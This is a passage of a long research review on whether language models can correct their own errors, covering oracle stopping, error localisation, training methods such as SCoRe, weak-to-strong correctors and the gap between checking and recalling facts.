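In 2023, Huang and colleagues asked models to review their answers and try again, up to twice. In one version, the experimenters compared each answer with the known solution and stopped once it was correct. In the other, the model itself decided whether to keep its answer.

With this oracle stopping, GPT-4's score rose from 191 to 195 right answers out of 200 (97.5%). Without it, the score fell from 191 to 183 after one round and to 178 (89.0%) after a second. By the break-even rule, GPT-4 needed a fix rate about 21 times its break rate to keep its score from falling, because only 9 of its 200 drafts were wrong.

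The theory of repeated correction by Yang and colleagues makes it possible to estimate both rates. If the fix rate r and the break rate b stay the same from round to round, accuracy after t rounds is

U − (1 − r − b)^t × (U − p),

where p is the share of right drafts and U = r/(r + b) is the level that accuracy approaches. GPT-4's three scores fit a fix rate of 32% and a break rate of 5.7%, which means that it fixed about three wrong drafts in the first round and broke about eleven right ones. Oracle stopping makes b zero and U equal to 1, so the formula becomes

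1 − (1 − r)^t × (1 − p).

With the same fix rate and two rounds, this gives 97.9%, within one question of the 97.5% that Huang and colleagues measured. The estimates are based on only a few answers, but they suggest that GPT-4 was about as good at fixing wrong answers in both versions, and that oracle stopping helped mainly by keeping GPT-4 from changing right answers.

Oracle stopping can also make a model look better at fixing errors than it is. On CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with five options, it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 89.7%. But guessing at random among the untried options would fix half of the wrong drafts in two rounds, raising accuracy to 87.9%. Without the oracle, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round.

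The same thing probably happened in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, where the experimenters told models when an answer was wrong but not where the error was. The accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 20% to 63% on multiple-choice science questions, but only from 7% to 12% on competition problems, which a model can't solve by elimination.

A model that detects more of its errors doesn't necessarily correct more of them. Li found that GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its own wrong solutions as wrong, far more than Claude 3 Haiku did, yet the two models corrected their errors at similar rates.

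### Why was the first answer wrong?

Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct itself didn't give the right answer in the first place. They argue that a well-trained model with a good prompt already gives about the best answer it can, and that a request to review the answer adds no information about the question and may push the model away from that answer. They tried three wordings of the request on GPT-4 Turbo, which had scored 84.0% on the multiple-choice questions. One round of review lowered its score with all three wordings, to between 74.5% and 81.5%.

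One reply is that a first answer depends partly on luck. A model usually picks each token with some randomness, so it can make a mistake on a problem that it solves most of the time. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) offer a second reply, that models often have the knowledge a question needs but fail to use it. For example, a strong model can often fill in part of a proof when it sees the rest, although it might not manage the whole proof alone.

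Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, reach a conclusion closer to that of Huang and colleagues. They gave people and five language models the same tasks, then showed them their first answers and let them revise. On 709 multiple-choice mathematics questions, people's average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%. The models' accuracy hardly changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 82.9% to 81.5% and DeepSeek-R1 from 94.8% to 95.3%. When guessing the rating that went with a film review, people improved and all five models got worse. Tests with two GPT-5 models showed the same pattern.

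Tao and colleagues argue that revising without outside information can't reduce uncertainty about the right answer, so a model that revises is just answering again. Their measurements support this description of the models they tested, but it can't be a general law, because the people in the study had no outside information either and still improved. Thinking for longer can help even without new information, just as recounting the letters on a page can.

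The researchers also had the models revise one another's answers. The models tended to move an answer towards what they would have written themselves, which helped when the model that wrote the answer was weaker than the reviser and did harm when it was as strong or stronger. This suggests that a small model will tend to make a large model's answers worse, at least if it hasn't been trained to correct them. When the researchers told models which answers were wrong, some did better than they would have by changing the answer at random, and others did worse.

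### Telling the model where the error is

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, also told the model where the error was. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2 Unicorn, a large Google model, to five kinds of puzzle: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, working out an order from clues, doing arithmetic in several steps, and closing brackets in the right order. In one solution, the model had to sort four words and left one out at the fourth step.

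People with no special expertise almost always agreed on where the first mistake was, though a program did most of the marking for the bracket puzzles. Language models did much worse. GPT-4, the best of five, named the right step or correctly said there was no mistake in 52.9% of cases. GPT-3.5 did so in less than 15%.

To test correction separately, Tyen and colleagues cut each solution off just before its first mistake. PaLM 2 then wrote a new version of that step, with up to eight tries to produce something different, and continued the solution to the end. As a control, they did the same from a randomly chosen step.

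| Puzzle | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers broken, true location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Order from clues | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Knowing the location of the error made fixes 1.7 to 3.5 times as common. Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck in self-correction. The table supports a weaker claim, because PaLM 2 still failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers to every kind of puzzle, even when it restarted from the location of the error. It also never had to repair the faulty step, since the experimenters had removed that step and everything after it.

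Correction could turn a right answer into a wrong one if the reasoning contained a wrong step that happened not to affect the answer. Tyen and colleagues point out that on the swapped-object puzzles, a model that started at 99% accuracy would fall to 92.8%, even when given the true locations of the errors.

A newer experiment found that knowing an error's location helped much less. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini tried to correct its own wrong solutions, which it was given in full. It fixed 16.9% with no hint and 19.9% when a detector with 8 billion parameters marked the suspect passages. Marking the true errors would have raised this only to about 20.3%. The problems may have been harder than Tyen's puzzles. GPT-4o-mini may also have repeated its errors because the faulty text was still in its input.

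These results suggest having a small model find the error and the large model fix it, which is a different division of work from the one in the argument for small correctors. Tyen and colleagues tried to train such a detector from PaLM 2 Otter, which is much smaller than Unicorn. They trained it on four kinds of puzzle and tested it on the fifth. Its accuracy averaged about 25%, which was better than Unicorn's when Unicorn was asked about a whole solution at once, but only equal to Unicorn's when Unicorn reasoned about each step in turn. They estimate from simulations that a detector needs to be right 60–70% of the time for this kind of correction to work well.

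### The same error in two places

Researchers can also control what a model has to find by planting the error. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. The errors ranged from "1 + 1 is 3" to faulty solutions of competition problems.

Tsui calls the difference between the two conditions the blind spot and defines it as

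1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

On school mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 97.4% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 65.5% when it was in its own reply. This relative drop, called the blind spot, was about 33%. The average blind spot across 14 open models that don't write out long reasoning before they answer was 64.5%.

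Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the blind spot. It raised DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy from 0.567 to 0.902, close to the 0.908 of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Qwen3 32B, with its reasoning mode switched off, rose from 0.045 to 0.793. Since the added word supplies no parameters or facts, these models must already have been able to reach the right answers.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their own replies. Tsui traces the difference to training data. In four common collections of example answers, the typical answer contains no words that signal a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however", while in two collections written by reasoning models it contains between 30 and 170. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 such examples, the blind spot shrank by 76%, although most of the examples were not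 about mathematics.

A model that notices an error in the user's message doesn't have to locate it, because it begins a fresh reply and can solve the problem from scratch. The comparison therefore shows that the model can reach the right answer, but not that it can repair the faulty one.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) tests relabeling a model's wrong statement as someone else's, a remedy based on the same effect. The experimenters choose which statement to relabel, and the paper describes finding the wrong statement as the harder problem.

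### A slip in the middle of an answer

Models sometimes recover from errors without being prompted to check their work. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) let a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, had another model insert an error, and then let the first model continue. In one problem, the inserted error changed the overtime rate from 1.2 to 1.5 times normal pay. Llama 3.3 70B calculated overtime pay of $15 an hour, then identified the discrepancy with the question and corrected the figure to $12.

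They also gave all the models the same altered openings, which makes it possible to compare models of different sizes on the same errors. These are the scores on school mathematics problems:

| Model | From scratch | Own opening with a slip | Shared opening with a slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
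| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

The smallest model could solve 88% of the problems but recovered from an error less than 11% of the time. For this model, correcting a solution was far harder than generating one. The five models were similar at solving the problems but very different at recovering, so the ability to solve a problem is a poor predictor of the ability to correct a faulty solution. The models differ in more than size, since QwQ and R1 are reasoning models.

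QwQ recovered much less often from openings that another model had written. Silver and colleagues suspect that the model starts to check itself only when the text so far is in its own style. A corrector that continues another model's draft could have the same problem.

### Training a model to correct itself

If models lack only a habit of checking their work, training might instill it. But Aviral Kumar and colleagues found that training a model on its own successful corrections works badly. They first asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve competition mathematics problems twice, showing it its first solution before the second attempt and warning that it might contain an error. Accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. After they trained the model on examples in which it had turned a wrong solution into a right one, the drop was larger, from 55.4% to 41.2%. When they added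 examples of right solutions left unchanged, the second attempt no longer lowered accuracy, but it raised it by only 0.4 points. In another variant, the model learned never to change an answer.

The paper identifies two causes. First, the recorded mistakes came from an earlier version of the model, and after training it made different ones. Second, the easiest way to score well on such examples is to write the best possible first answer and then barely change it.

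SCoRe uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and receives a reward for good ones, so it practises on the mistakes it currently makes. In the first stage, the reward depends on the second answer, while a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. In the second stage, both answers count, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse. At test time, the model gets no information about whether its first answer was right.

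After this training, the second attempt added 4.4 points instead of subtracting 11.2, an improvement of 15.6. The model fixed 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from about 9.5%. The share of problems on which it spoiled a right answer fell from 15.8% to 1.4%. That drop accounts for about 14 of the 15.6 points, so the model mostly learned when to leave an answer alone. It could sometimes fix more than a slip, though. In one example, it first treated an alternating sequence as steadily falling, then recognised its mistake and solved the problem.

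*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains models on single reasoning steps. A model first learns to prefer right steps to wrong ones. It then learns to stop after a wrong step, flag it and write a better one. Together, the two stages raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 points on competition problems and 0.7 on school problems across seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. An earlier method that uses only the first kind of training gained 0.9 and 0.3 points respectively, so the first stage seems to account for most of the gain on competition problems.

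Flagging more errors didn't make a model more accurate. With Llama 3.1 8B, two older methods flagged 50% and 55% of wrong steps and scored below 49% on competition problems, while a newer method flagged 33% and scored 51%.

### Room to revise

Models might correct themselves badly because they can't go back and change a token. Some diffusion language models can overwrite any token at any time. They start from random tokens and improve the whole text over many passes. In *Sumi 墨*, Ye, Kudo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model of this kind and gave it up to seven extra passes over its finished answers to 120 questions.

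The model used the extra passes, overwriting at least one token in 58% to 100% of the additional steps, depending on the task. But it mostly changed a token and then changed it back. At most 1% of the final tokens differed from the first version, only one of the 120 answers changed, and accuracy stayed the same. The test was small, and nobody had trained the model to follow instructions or to look for errors. Still, in this test, having the freedom and computation to revise wasn't enough to improve accuracy.

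### Errors that nobody planted

Most of the encouraging results come from planted errors. An experimenter can plant an error in any solution, including one to a problem that is easy for the model, whereas a model's own errors are concentrated in problems that are hard for it. When Tsui showed three small models their own uncorrected errors as if a user had made them, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of its own errors a model could have caught. The models may have been unable to fix the rest.

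Training on planted errors doesn't carry over well to real ones either. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), models learned to correct errors inserted in their training examples but not their own, even on toy tasks. The planted errors covered the same general types as the real ones. But a real error arises from what the model has already written, and it looks like a reasonable next step to that model.

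Planted errors also tend to be local. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the error is a single false sum, such as 3 + 4 = 6. Silver and colleagues warn that the slips they planted may be unusually easy to notice, and suggest planting errors that change the direction of a solution. The errors in Tsui's school problems include misread questions and bad plans, but most of the models could solve those problems when they started from scratch.

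When a solution contains a local slip and the model can solve the problem, the main difficulty is noticing the slip and leaving the rest unchanged. A small corrector might learn to do both. The experiments provide much less evidence about solutions that take the wrong approach from the first line. Such a solution may have no single faulty step, and cutting it off before the first mistake would leave only the question.

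## Reasoning errors, from local slips to wrong approaches

How much of a wrong solution a corrector can keep depends on where the reasoning went wrong. Suppose a cyclist rides to a town at 12 km/h and returns by the same road at 8 km/h, and the whole trip takes 5 hours. If the town is d km away, the ride out takes d/12 hours and the ride back d/8 hours, so d/12 + d/8 = 5. Multiplying by 24 gives 5d = 120, so the town is 24 km away.

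One draft follows these steps but divides 120 by 5 and gets 25. Another averages the two speeds to get 10 km/h and writes 2d = 10 × 5, so it also gets 25. Both answers have the same single wrong digit.

In the draft with the division slip, only the last number has to change. The corrector has to divide 120 by 5, but it doesn't have to know how to set up the equation. In the average-speed draft, all the arithmetic is correct, but the two speeds are given equal weight even though the cyclist spends longer riding at 8 km/h than at 12. The corrector can reuse little except the figures from the question and the fact that the round trip is 2d. It could keep the layout and replace 10 km/h with the true average, 9.6, but to find 9.6 it has to add d/12 and d/8, which amounts to solving the problem from scratch.

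Checking the answer doesn't avoid this. A 25 km ride each way would take about 5 hours and 12 minutes, so both drafts must be wrong, but a corrector that can calculate that time already has the right equation.

A misread question doesn't always ruin the rest of a solution. *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Betty, who has half the money for a 100-dollar wallet. Her parents give her 15 dollars and her grandparents give her twice as much. The draft leaves out the 50 dollars she already had and puts the amount she still needs at 55 dollars. A corrector can keep nearly all of this and subtract the 50.

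### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

Li's error depth hypothesis is that stronger models make fewer errors, but that those errors are more like the one in the average-speed draft. In the experiment behind it, published in January 2026, Li gave three models 500 of the harder problems from a school mathematics set and asked each to correct its own wrong solutions. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

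| Model | Wrong solutions | Fixed in one attempt | Fixed with a location hint | Fixed within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 5, or 17% (6–35%) | 8, or 27% | 6, or 20% (8–39%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 45, or 27% (20–34%) | 26, or 15% | 114, or 68% (60–75%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 43, or 29% (22–37%) | 19, or 13% | 90, or 61% (53–69%) |

DeepSeek, the strongest of the three models, fixed the smallest share of errors in one attempt, but the intervals overlap. If its true fix rate matched that of the other two, it would still fix five or fewer of 30 errors about one time in eight.

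The results for three rounds of checking and solving again are better evidence, because that gap is too large to be due to chance. They fit the hypothesis, but they may only mean that a weak model fails on many problems it could solve on another try. A model that gets 94% right has few such failures left. Some of its 30 errors may come from ambiguous questions or mistakes in the answer key, which no corrector could fix.

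The evidence about depth itself is weaker. Each model classified its own errors. DeepSeek attributed 77% of its errors to set-up or logic, while GPT-3.5 attributed 62% to calculation. (DeepSeek's shares for the three types, 44%, 33% and 22%, can't come from a total of 30 errors, though they could come from 9, 18 or 27.) Claude attributed only 37% of its errors to calculation, yet it fixed slightly more of its errors than GPT-3.5 did. Li doesn't report how often the models fixed each type, which would be the most direct test. Forgetting Betty's savings would presumably count as a set-up error, although it is easy to correct.

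Li also writes that hints about an error's location hurt all the models, but in the table, DeepSeek improves from 5 fixes to 8 with hints. The hints were the models' own guesses, so the result doesn't conflict with Tyen and colleagues' finding that giving models the true location helps.

All three models are old. Stav and colleagues tested newer ones, and their counts give these fix rates for logic puzzles and for open-ended reasoning questions:

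| Model | Puzzles: first accuracy | Puzzles: fix rate | Open-ended: first accuracy | Open-ended: fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% | 50% | 17% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% | 58% | 38% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 74% | 29% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% | 68% | 35% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97% | 100% | 81% | 9% |

On the puzzles, the more accurate models generally fixed a larger share of their errors, which is the opposite of Li's pattern. On the open-ended questions, Gemini 3 Pro fixed the smallest share, as Li would predict, but the other four models don't follow the pattern. The results probably differ because the puzzles are easy to check. Stav and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how easy each kind of reasoning question was to check. Revision tended to help more on the kinds rated easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65).

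*CritICL* (Wu, He et al., 2026) found that large and small models make much the same kinds of error. GPT-4o-mini classified the errors, and it agreed with human labelers almost as well as they agreed with one another. The rankings of error types by frequency for the 1.5-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models had a correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean the same order. This is evidence against the hypothesis, but it isn't decisive, because two errors of the same type can differ in depth.

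An experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained Llama 2 13B on its own correct solutions, which raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 37.2% to 42.7%. Before this training, a corrector that knew which drafts were wrong fixed 14% of them. Afterwards, a corrector retrained on the improved model's errors fixed 15%. The remaining errors were therefore no harder to fix, but the generator had improved only slightly.

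There is better evidence that strong models' errors are harder to notice. Zhou and colleagues found this across 15 models and checked whether problem difficulty could explain it. Verifiers rejected more correct answers on harder problems, but their ability to catch wrong ones showed no clear trend as difficulty increased.

The errors that were once most common in office work have largely disappeared. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that GPT-4 often sent information to the wrong email address in early 2024, while today's best models almost never do. These models still sometimes misinterpret data. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to compare the percentage growth in engaged users with the growth in average session duration, but it used the latest duration instead of its growth. A corrector could fix this misreading by replacing one number.

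### Small correctors with strong verifiers

Zhang and colleagues tested how well small models correct reasoning when another model decides which drafts need correcting. They trained Gemma 7B and Llama 2 13B to criticise and rewrite their own wrong solutions. To make the training examples, they showed each model a wrong solution beside a right one and asked it to explain the error. They kept only the explanations that then led the model to the right answer. For mathematics, these were 9% of Gemma's explanations and 26% of Llama's.

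Gemma solved 36.3% of the school mathematics problems in its first drafts. Its accuracy after correction depended on the verifier:

| Verifier | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|
| Gemma, trained to judge its own answers | 36.7% |
| GPT-4 | 42.5% |
| The answer key | 47.4% |

A poor verifier can greatly reduce accuracy. When GPT-3.5 chose which drafts to correct for the improved Llama, accuracy fell from 42.7% to 31.5%.

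Zhang and colleagues conclude that the verifier limits self-correction more than the corrector does. Their results support this for the choice between available verifiers, but even with the answer key as an error-free verifier, Gemma fixed only 17% of its wrong drafts. Training had raised that share from 2%, but more than half of the final answers were still wrong.

Using GPT-4 this way also makes little sense if the aim is to use large models less. GPT-4 got about 95% of such problems right when Huang and colleagues tested it, so it could have answered the questions itself. A strong verifier is more useful when it takes little compute, such as a program that runs tests or a small model trained to check. Chen and colleagues used such a model in their experiments, where the same training also helped models recover from errors in the middle of a solution.

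A good checker can't make up for a corrector that doesn't act on the checker's results. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, used a tool for identifying dead web links. The model kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were dead. With the larger GPT-5.1, 0.6% were dead.

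Stronger models also leave many errors uncorrected after detailed feedback. *CCTU* (2026) tests whether models can use software tools while obeying complicated constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its errors, every other model corrected less than 60%, and OpenAI's o3 corrected 19%. Longer reasoning helped some models and made others worse, apparently because they became more committed to a wrong approach.

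### Restating the problem

When a draft takes the wrong approach, it may be better to return to the question than to criticise the draft. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that does this, called SELF-THOUGHT. After writing a first answer, the model describes the problem in general terms, listing the known quantities, constraints and problem type. It then writes a new answer using this description, the question and its first answer. For the cyclist, a good description would state that the two distances are equal and the two times add up to 5 hours, which leads almost directly to the right equation.

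Wan and colleagues tested the method on number puzzles, word sorting, chess problems and two years of a mathematics competition, the AIME. These are the average scores before and after one revision:

| Model | First answer | After SELF-THOUGHT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 51% |
| o3-mini | 73% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69% | 72% |

Four methods that criticise the answer lowered GPT-4o-mini's average to between 23% and 27%. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, gained much less from SELF-THOUGHT, perhaps because they already analyse the problem before answering.

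Most of GPT-4o-mini's improvement came from number puzzles (39% to 88%) and word sorting (55% to 100%), where one procedure works for every question. On the AIME problems, its score rose from 20% to 30% for one year and from 7% to 20% for the other, but each year has only 30 questions, so the gains amount to three and four more correct answers.

With SELF-THOUGHT, the model may be solving the problem again with a better plan rather than correcting the draft. Wan and colleagues compared SELF-THOUGHT with three variants that change or remove the description, but with none that keeps the description and hides the first answer.

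A description written by one model can also help another. Wan and colleagues took one description for each task from GPT-4o-mini's successful corrections and gave it to other models. Qwen2.5 7B's score rose from 11% to 28%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 28% to 62%. GPT-4o-mini's first answers had been only slightly better than Llama's, so a model doesn't have to be much stronger than another to give it a useful plan. But these descriptions came only from cases where the plan was already known to have worked.

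### What a weaker model can add

*Woodpecker Distillation* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a weaker model can help a stronger one with reasoning. The stronger model, Qwen3 4B, averaged 53.4% on five sets of mathematics problems, and the weaker one, Gemma 3 4B, averaged 36.8%. The researchers cut off Qwen's incorrect solutions partway through, Gemma added a short hint, and Qwen continued from there. For comparison, Qwen also continued from the same points without a hint.

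Each method had 16 tries per problem, and a problem counted as solved if an automatic checker with the right answers accepted any of them. Without hints, Qwen solved 24.21% (about 199) of the roughly 822 problems it had previously failed. With hints, it solved 26.16% (about 215), only about 16 more. On the 2025 AIME, the reported gain of 4.76 points is a single problem.

This shows that a model can help with problems that a better model has failed to solve, but Gemma wasn't correcting solutions by itself. Qwen did the rest of the reasoning, and without the checker nobody would know which of the 16 answers to use. Gemma also wasn't smaller than Qwen, since both have about 4 billion parameters.

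Wang and colleagues then used the hints to train Qwen. At each chosen point in a solution, they collected 16 hints and separated those that led to right answers from those that led to wrong ones. Let p(v) be Qwen's usual probability for the next token v, and let p₊(v) and p₋(v) be its average probabilities after successful and unsuccessful hints. They trained Qwen, without showing it the hints, towards a new probability proportional to

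p(v) × (p₊(v) / p₋(v))².

If a token has a probability of 0.12 after successful hints and 0.08 after unsuccessful ones, its weight goes up by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25. (The method also limits extreme ratios and gives less weight to places where the two kinds of hint have similar effects.)

After this training, Qwen solved 54.8% of the problems without hints, compared with 53.4% before and 53.8% after training on its own correct solutions. Accuracy did not improve when Qwen wrote the hints itself, which suggests that Gemma helped because it made different suggestions. The checker mattered at least as much. When the researchers trained Qwen only towards the effects of successful hints, without contrasting them with unsuccessful ones, its accuracy fell to 22.1%. Writing hints took less than 1% of the computing time, while completing and checking the solutions took 86%.

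Wang and colleagues expect the method to work less well when the strong model can't solve the problem or has planned the whole solution badly. If so, it would work less well on many of the deep errors that Li describes.

Weaker models' mistakes can also be useful. Wu and colleagues collected wrong answers from small models and had GPT-4o-mini explain the errors. They then put up to five of these examples, chosen to match the most common errors in that family of models, into a larger model's prompt. This guards against errors before the larger model answers, so there is no draft to correct.

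Qwen2.5 72B scored 80.5% on a large set of competition problems with five ordinary worked examples, and 84.0% with the small models' errors and GPT-4o-mini's explanations. The errors without explanations gave 81.0%, about the same as well-chosen correct solutions, so the small models' mistakes helped little without a more capable model's explanations. Taking the most common of five answers reached 83.2% but used nearly 30% more tokens. Across five problem sets, the gain from explained errors over the best alternative was statistically significant only on this set (0.8 points) and in the overall average (0.3 points).

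*Verify to Amplify* (2026) gives a general condition for when several weak generators can solve a problem together. It assumes a verifier that can check whether the next step is right, provided all the earlier steps are. The generators succeed with high probability if, at every step, at least one of them has a reasonable chance of writing a correct next step. This can be a different generator each time, so one model might handle the calculus in a problem and another the geometry.

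Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the best generator for each step gets it right 20% of the time. If each step is written once, without checks, the whole solution will be right about once in ten million attempts. If each step gets 30 tries and the verifier never makes a mistake, the chance that every try at a given step fails is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.12%, so the whole solution succeeds almost 99% of the time.

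By this condition, a weaker model can help even if it can't solve the whole problem, as long as it sometimes gets right the one step that the stronger model nearly always gets wrong. In the cyclist problem, the weaker model would only need to suggest adding the times instead of averaging the speeds, provided the stronger model could do the algebra and there were a reliable way to tell that suggestion from bad ones.

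## Factual errors and knowledge the corrector lacks

Suppose a draft gives London as the capital of France. A corrector may reject this because it has learned that London is the capital of the United Kingdom, but it must still produce "Paris" to correct the sentence. Recognising a true statement, rejecting a false one and recalling the replacement are separate abilities, and a model can have one without the others. Similarly, people often recognise a name on a list when they could not have recalled it unprompted.

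### Teaching models invented facts

Real facts are poorly suited to studying this because outsiders rarely know how often a given fact appeared in a model's training data. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre therefore invented 150 facts on subjects such as politics, medicine and religion. One is that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models on ten differently worded sentences about each fact. Each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2) supplied one model with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion. They then asked the models to name the cure and to judge whether a proposed cure was right. The training sentences contained neither kind of question.

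In all four families, models learned to judge the facts before they could recall them. For a while, they judged well above chance and recalled almost nothing. The gap usually closed with more training, though it never did for the smaller Phi-4 model. Developers can't see the gap in the training loss, which may fall steadily while the gap opens and closes.

Next, the researchers trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models' recall of the invented facts collapsed. Their ability to check those facts declined more slowly and then levelled off, remaining higher in the larger models. A corrector retrained for a new task could therefore forget the correct facts but still spot many of the errors.

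In the last phase, the researchers changed the answer in every training sentence. The models soon gave the new answer and almost never the old one. But when asked whether each answer was right, they said yes to both. No training sentence had stated that the old answer was now wrong. This is the reverse of the Paris problem, because the corrector has the replacement but doesn't identify the old answer as wrong, so it would leave an outdated draft unchanged.

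These results seem to conflict with those of Song and colleagues, who found no gap on trivia questions. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the models in that study had been exposed to the facts often enough to both recall and check them. Alternatively, Song's models may have been judging their own answers, and a model that has learned a false association will probably give the wrong answer and then accept it.

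### Basketball scores and share prices

The same researchers looked for these patterns in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, using real facts from 2002 to 2024: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, final scores of NBA basketball games and winning lottery numbers. The models could neither recall nor check facts about the oldest and least reported events. They could check but not recall facts about events with somewhat better coverage, and they could do both for events with the best coverage.

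For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 recalled the score 50% of the time, accepted the true score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. If recalling the true score is independent of rejecting a false one, a corrector with these rates would reject a wrong score in a draft and supply the true one in 0.88 × 0.50 = 44% of cases. In another 44%, it would reject the wrong score but be unable to replace it, and in the remaining 12% it would let the error through.

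Independence is probably the wrong assumption, since a model should be better at detecting errors about the games it can recall. But the estimate doesn't depend on it much, because even without it, the share of errors that the corrector flags but can't replace must lie between 38% (0.88 − 0.50) and 50%.

The real figures could well be worse. The researchers made the false scores by randomly shifting true ones by 1 to 10 points, and a model may be worse at detecting its own mistakes. If the same model wrote the draft, a wrong score also suggests that the model hasn't learned the right one, so 50% would be too high.

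These models also retain old answers. When asked about Billboard's weekly song chart, they were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held the same position the week before or after than if it was picked at random from the top ten.

### What smaller models know

The table gives averages over share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. "Checking" is the average of the two columns before it, and the gap is checking minus recall, in points. Rounding accounts for small discrepancies.

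| Model | Recall | Accepts true | Rejects false | Checking | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% | 28 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% | 33 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% | 31 |

Davidson and colleagues conclude that distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, widens the gap between checking and recall. The smaller models may also differ from the larger ones in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distillation. The gap widens because both abilities decline in the smaller models and recall declines faster, so the wider gap is no advantage for a small corrector. GPT 5.4 nano has the widest gap, yet it checked answers less accurately than a coin toss would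 have.

Smaller models also knew very little that the largest model in their family didn't. Right answers that the largest model missed came to about 7% for GPT 5.4 mini and zero for nano, and to about 6% and 1% for the two smaller Gemini models. A small corrector from the generator's own family is therefore unlikely to supply a fact that the generator lacks. Aligner, which came from other families, didn't make GPT-4 more truthful either.

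A corrector from another model family can still have knowledge that the generator lacks. When exactly one of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 was right, it was GPT 5.4 in about 15% of cases, even though Gemini did better on all three kinds of fact. But both models accepted the same false basketball score 2.3 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent.

Some of these failures occur because the model lacks the knowledge, and others because it has the knowledge but can't recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the two using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it after reading the article up to the point where the fact appears. It counted the fact as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it without the article, two in each direction.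 For example, a model had to say both where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

Among the Gemma 3 models, the share of facts that were neither stored nor known fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third without thinking first. So a very small corrector mostly lacks the facts, while a large one mostly has trouble retrieving them.

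The models did worse on questions that reversed the order in the article, but only when they had to produce the answer themselves. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. With four options to choose from, none of the 13 models was clearly worse in reverse, and nine were better. A corrector that can't recall a fact may still recognize it if something else supplies the candidates.

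### Does thinking longer help?

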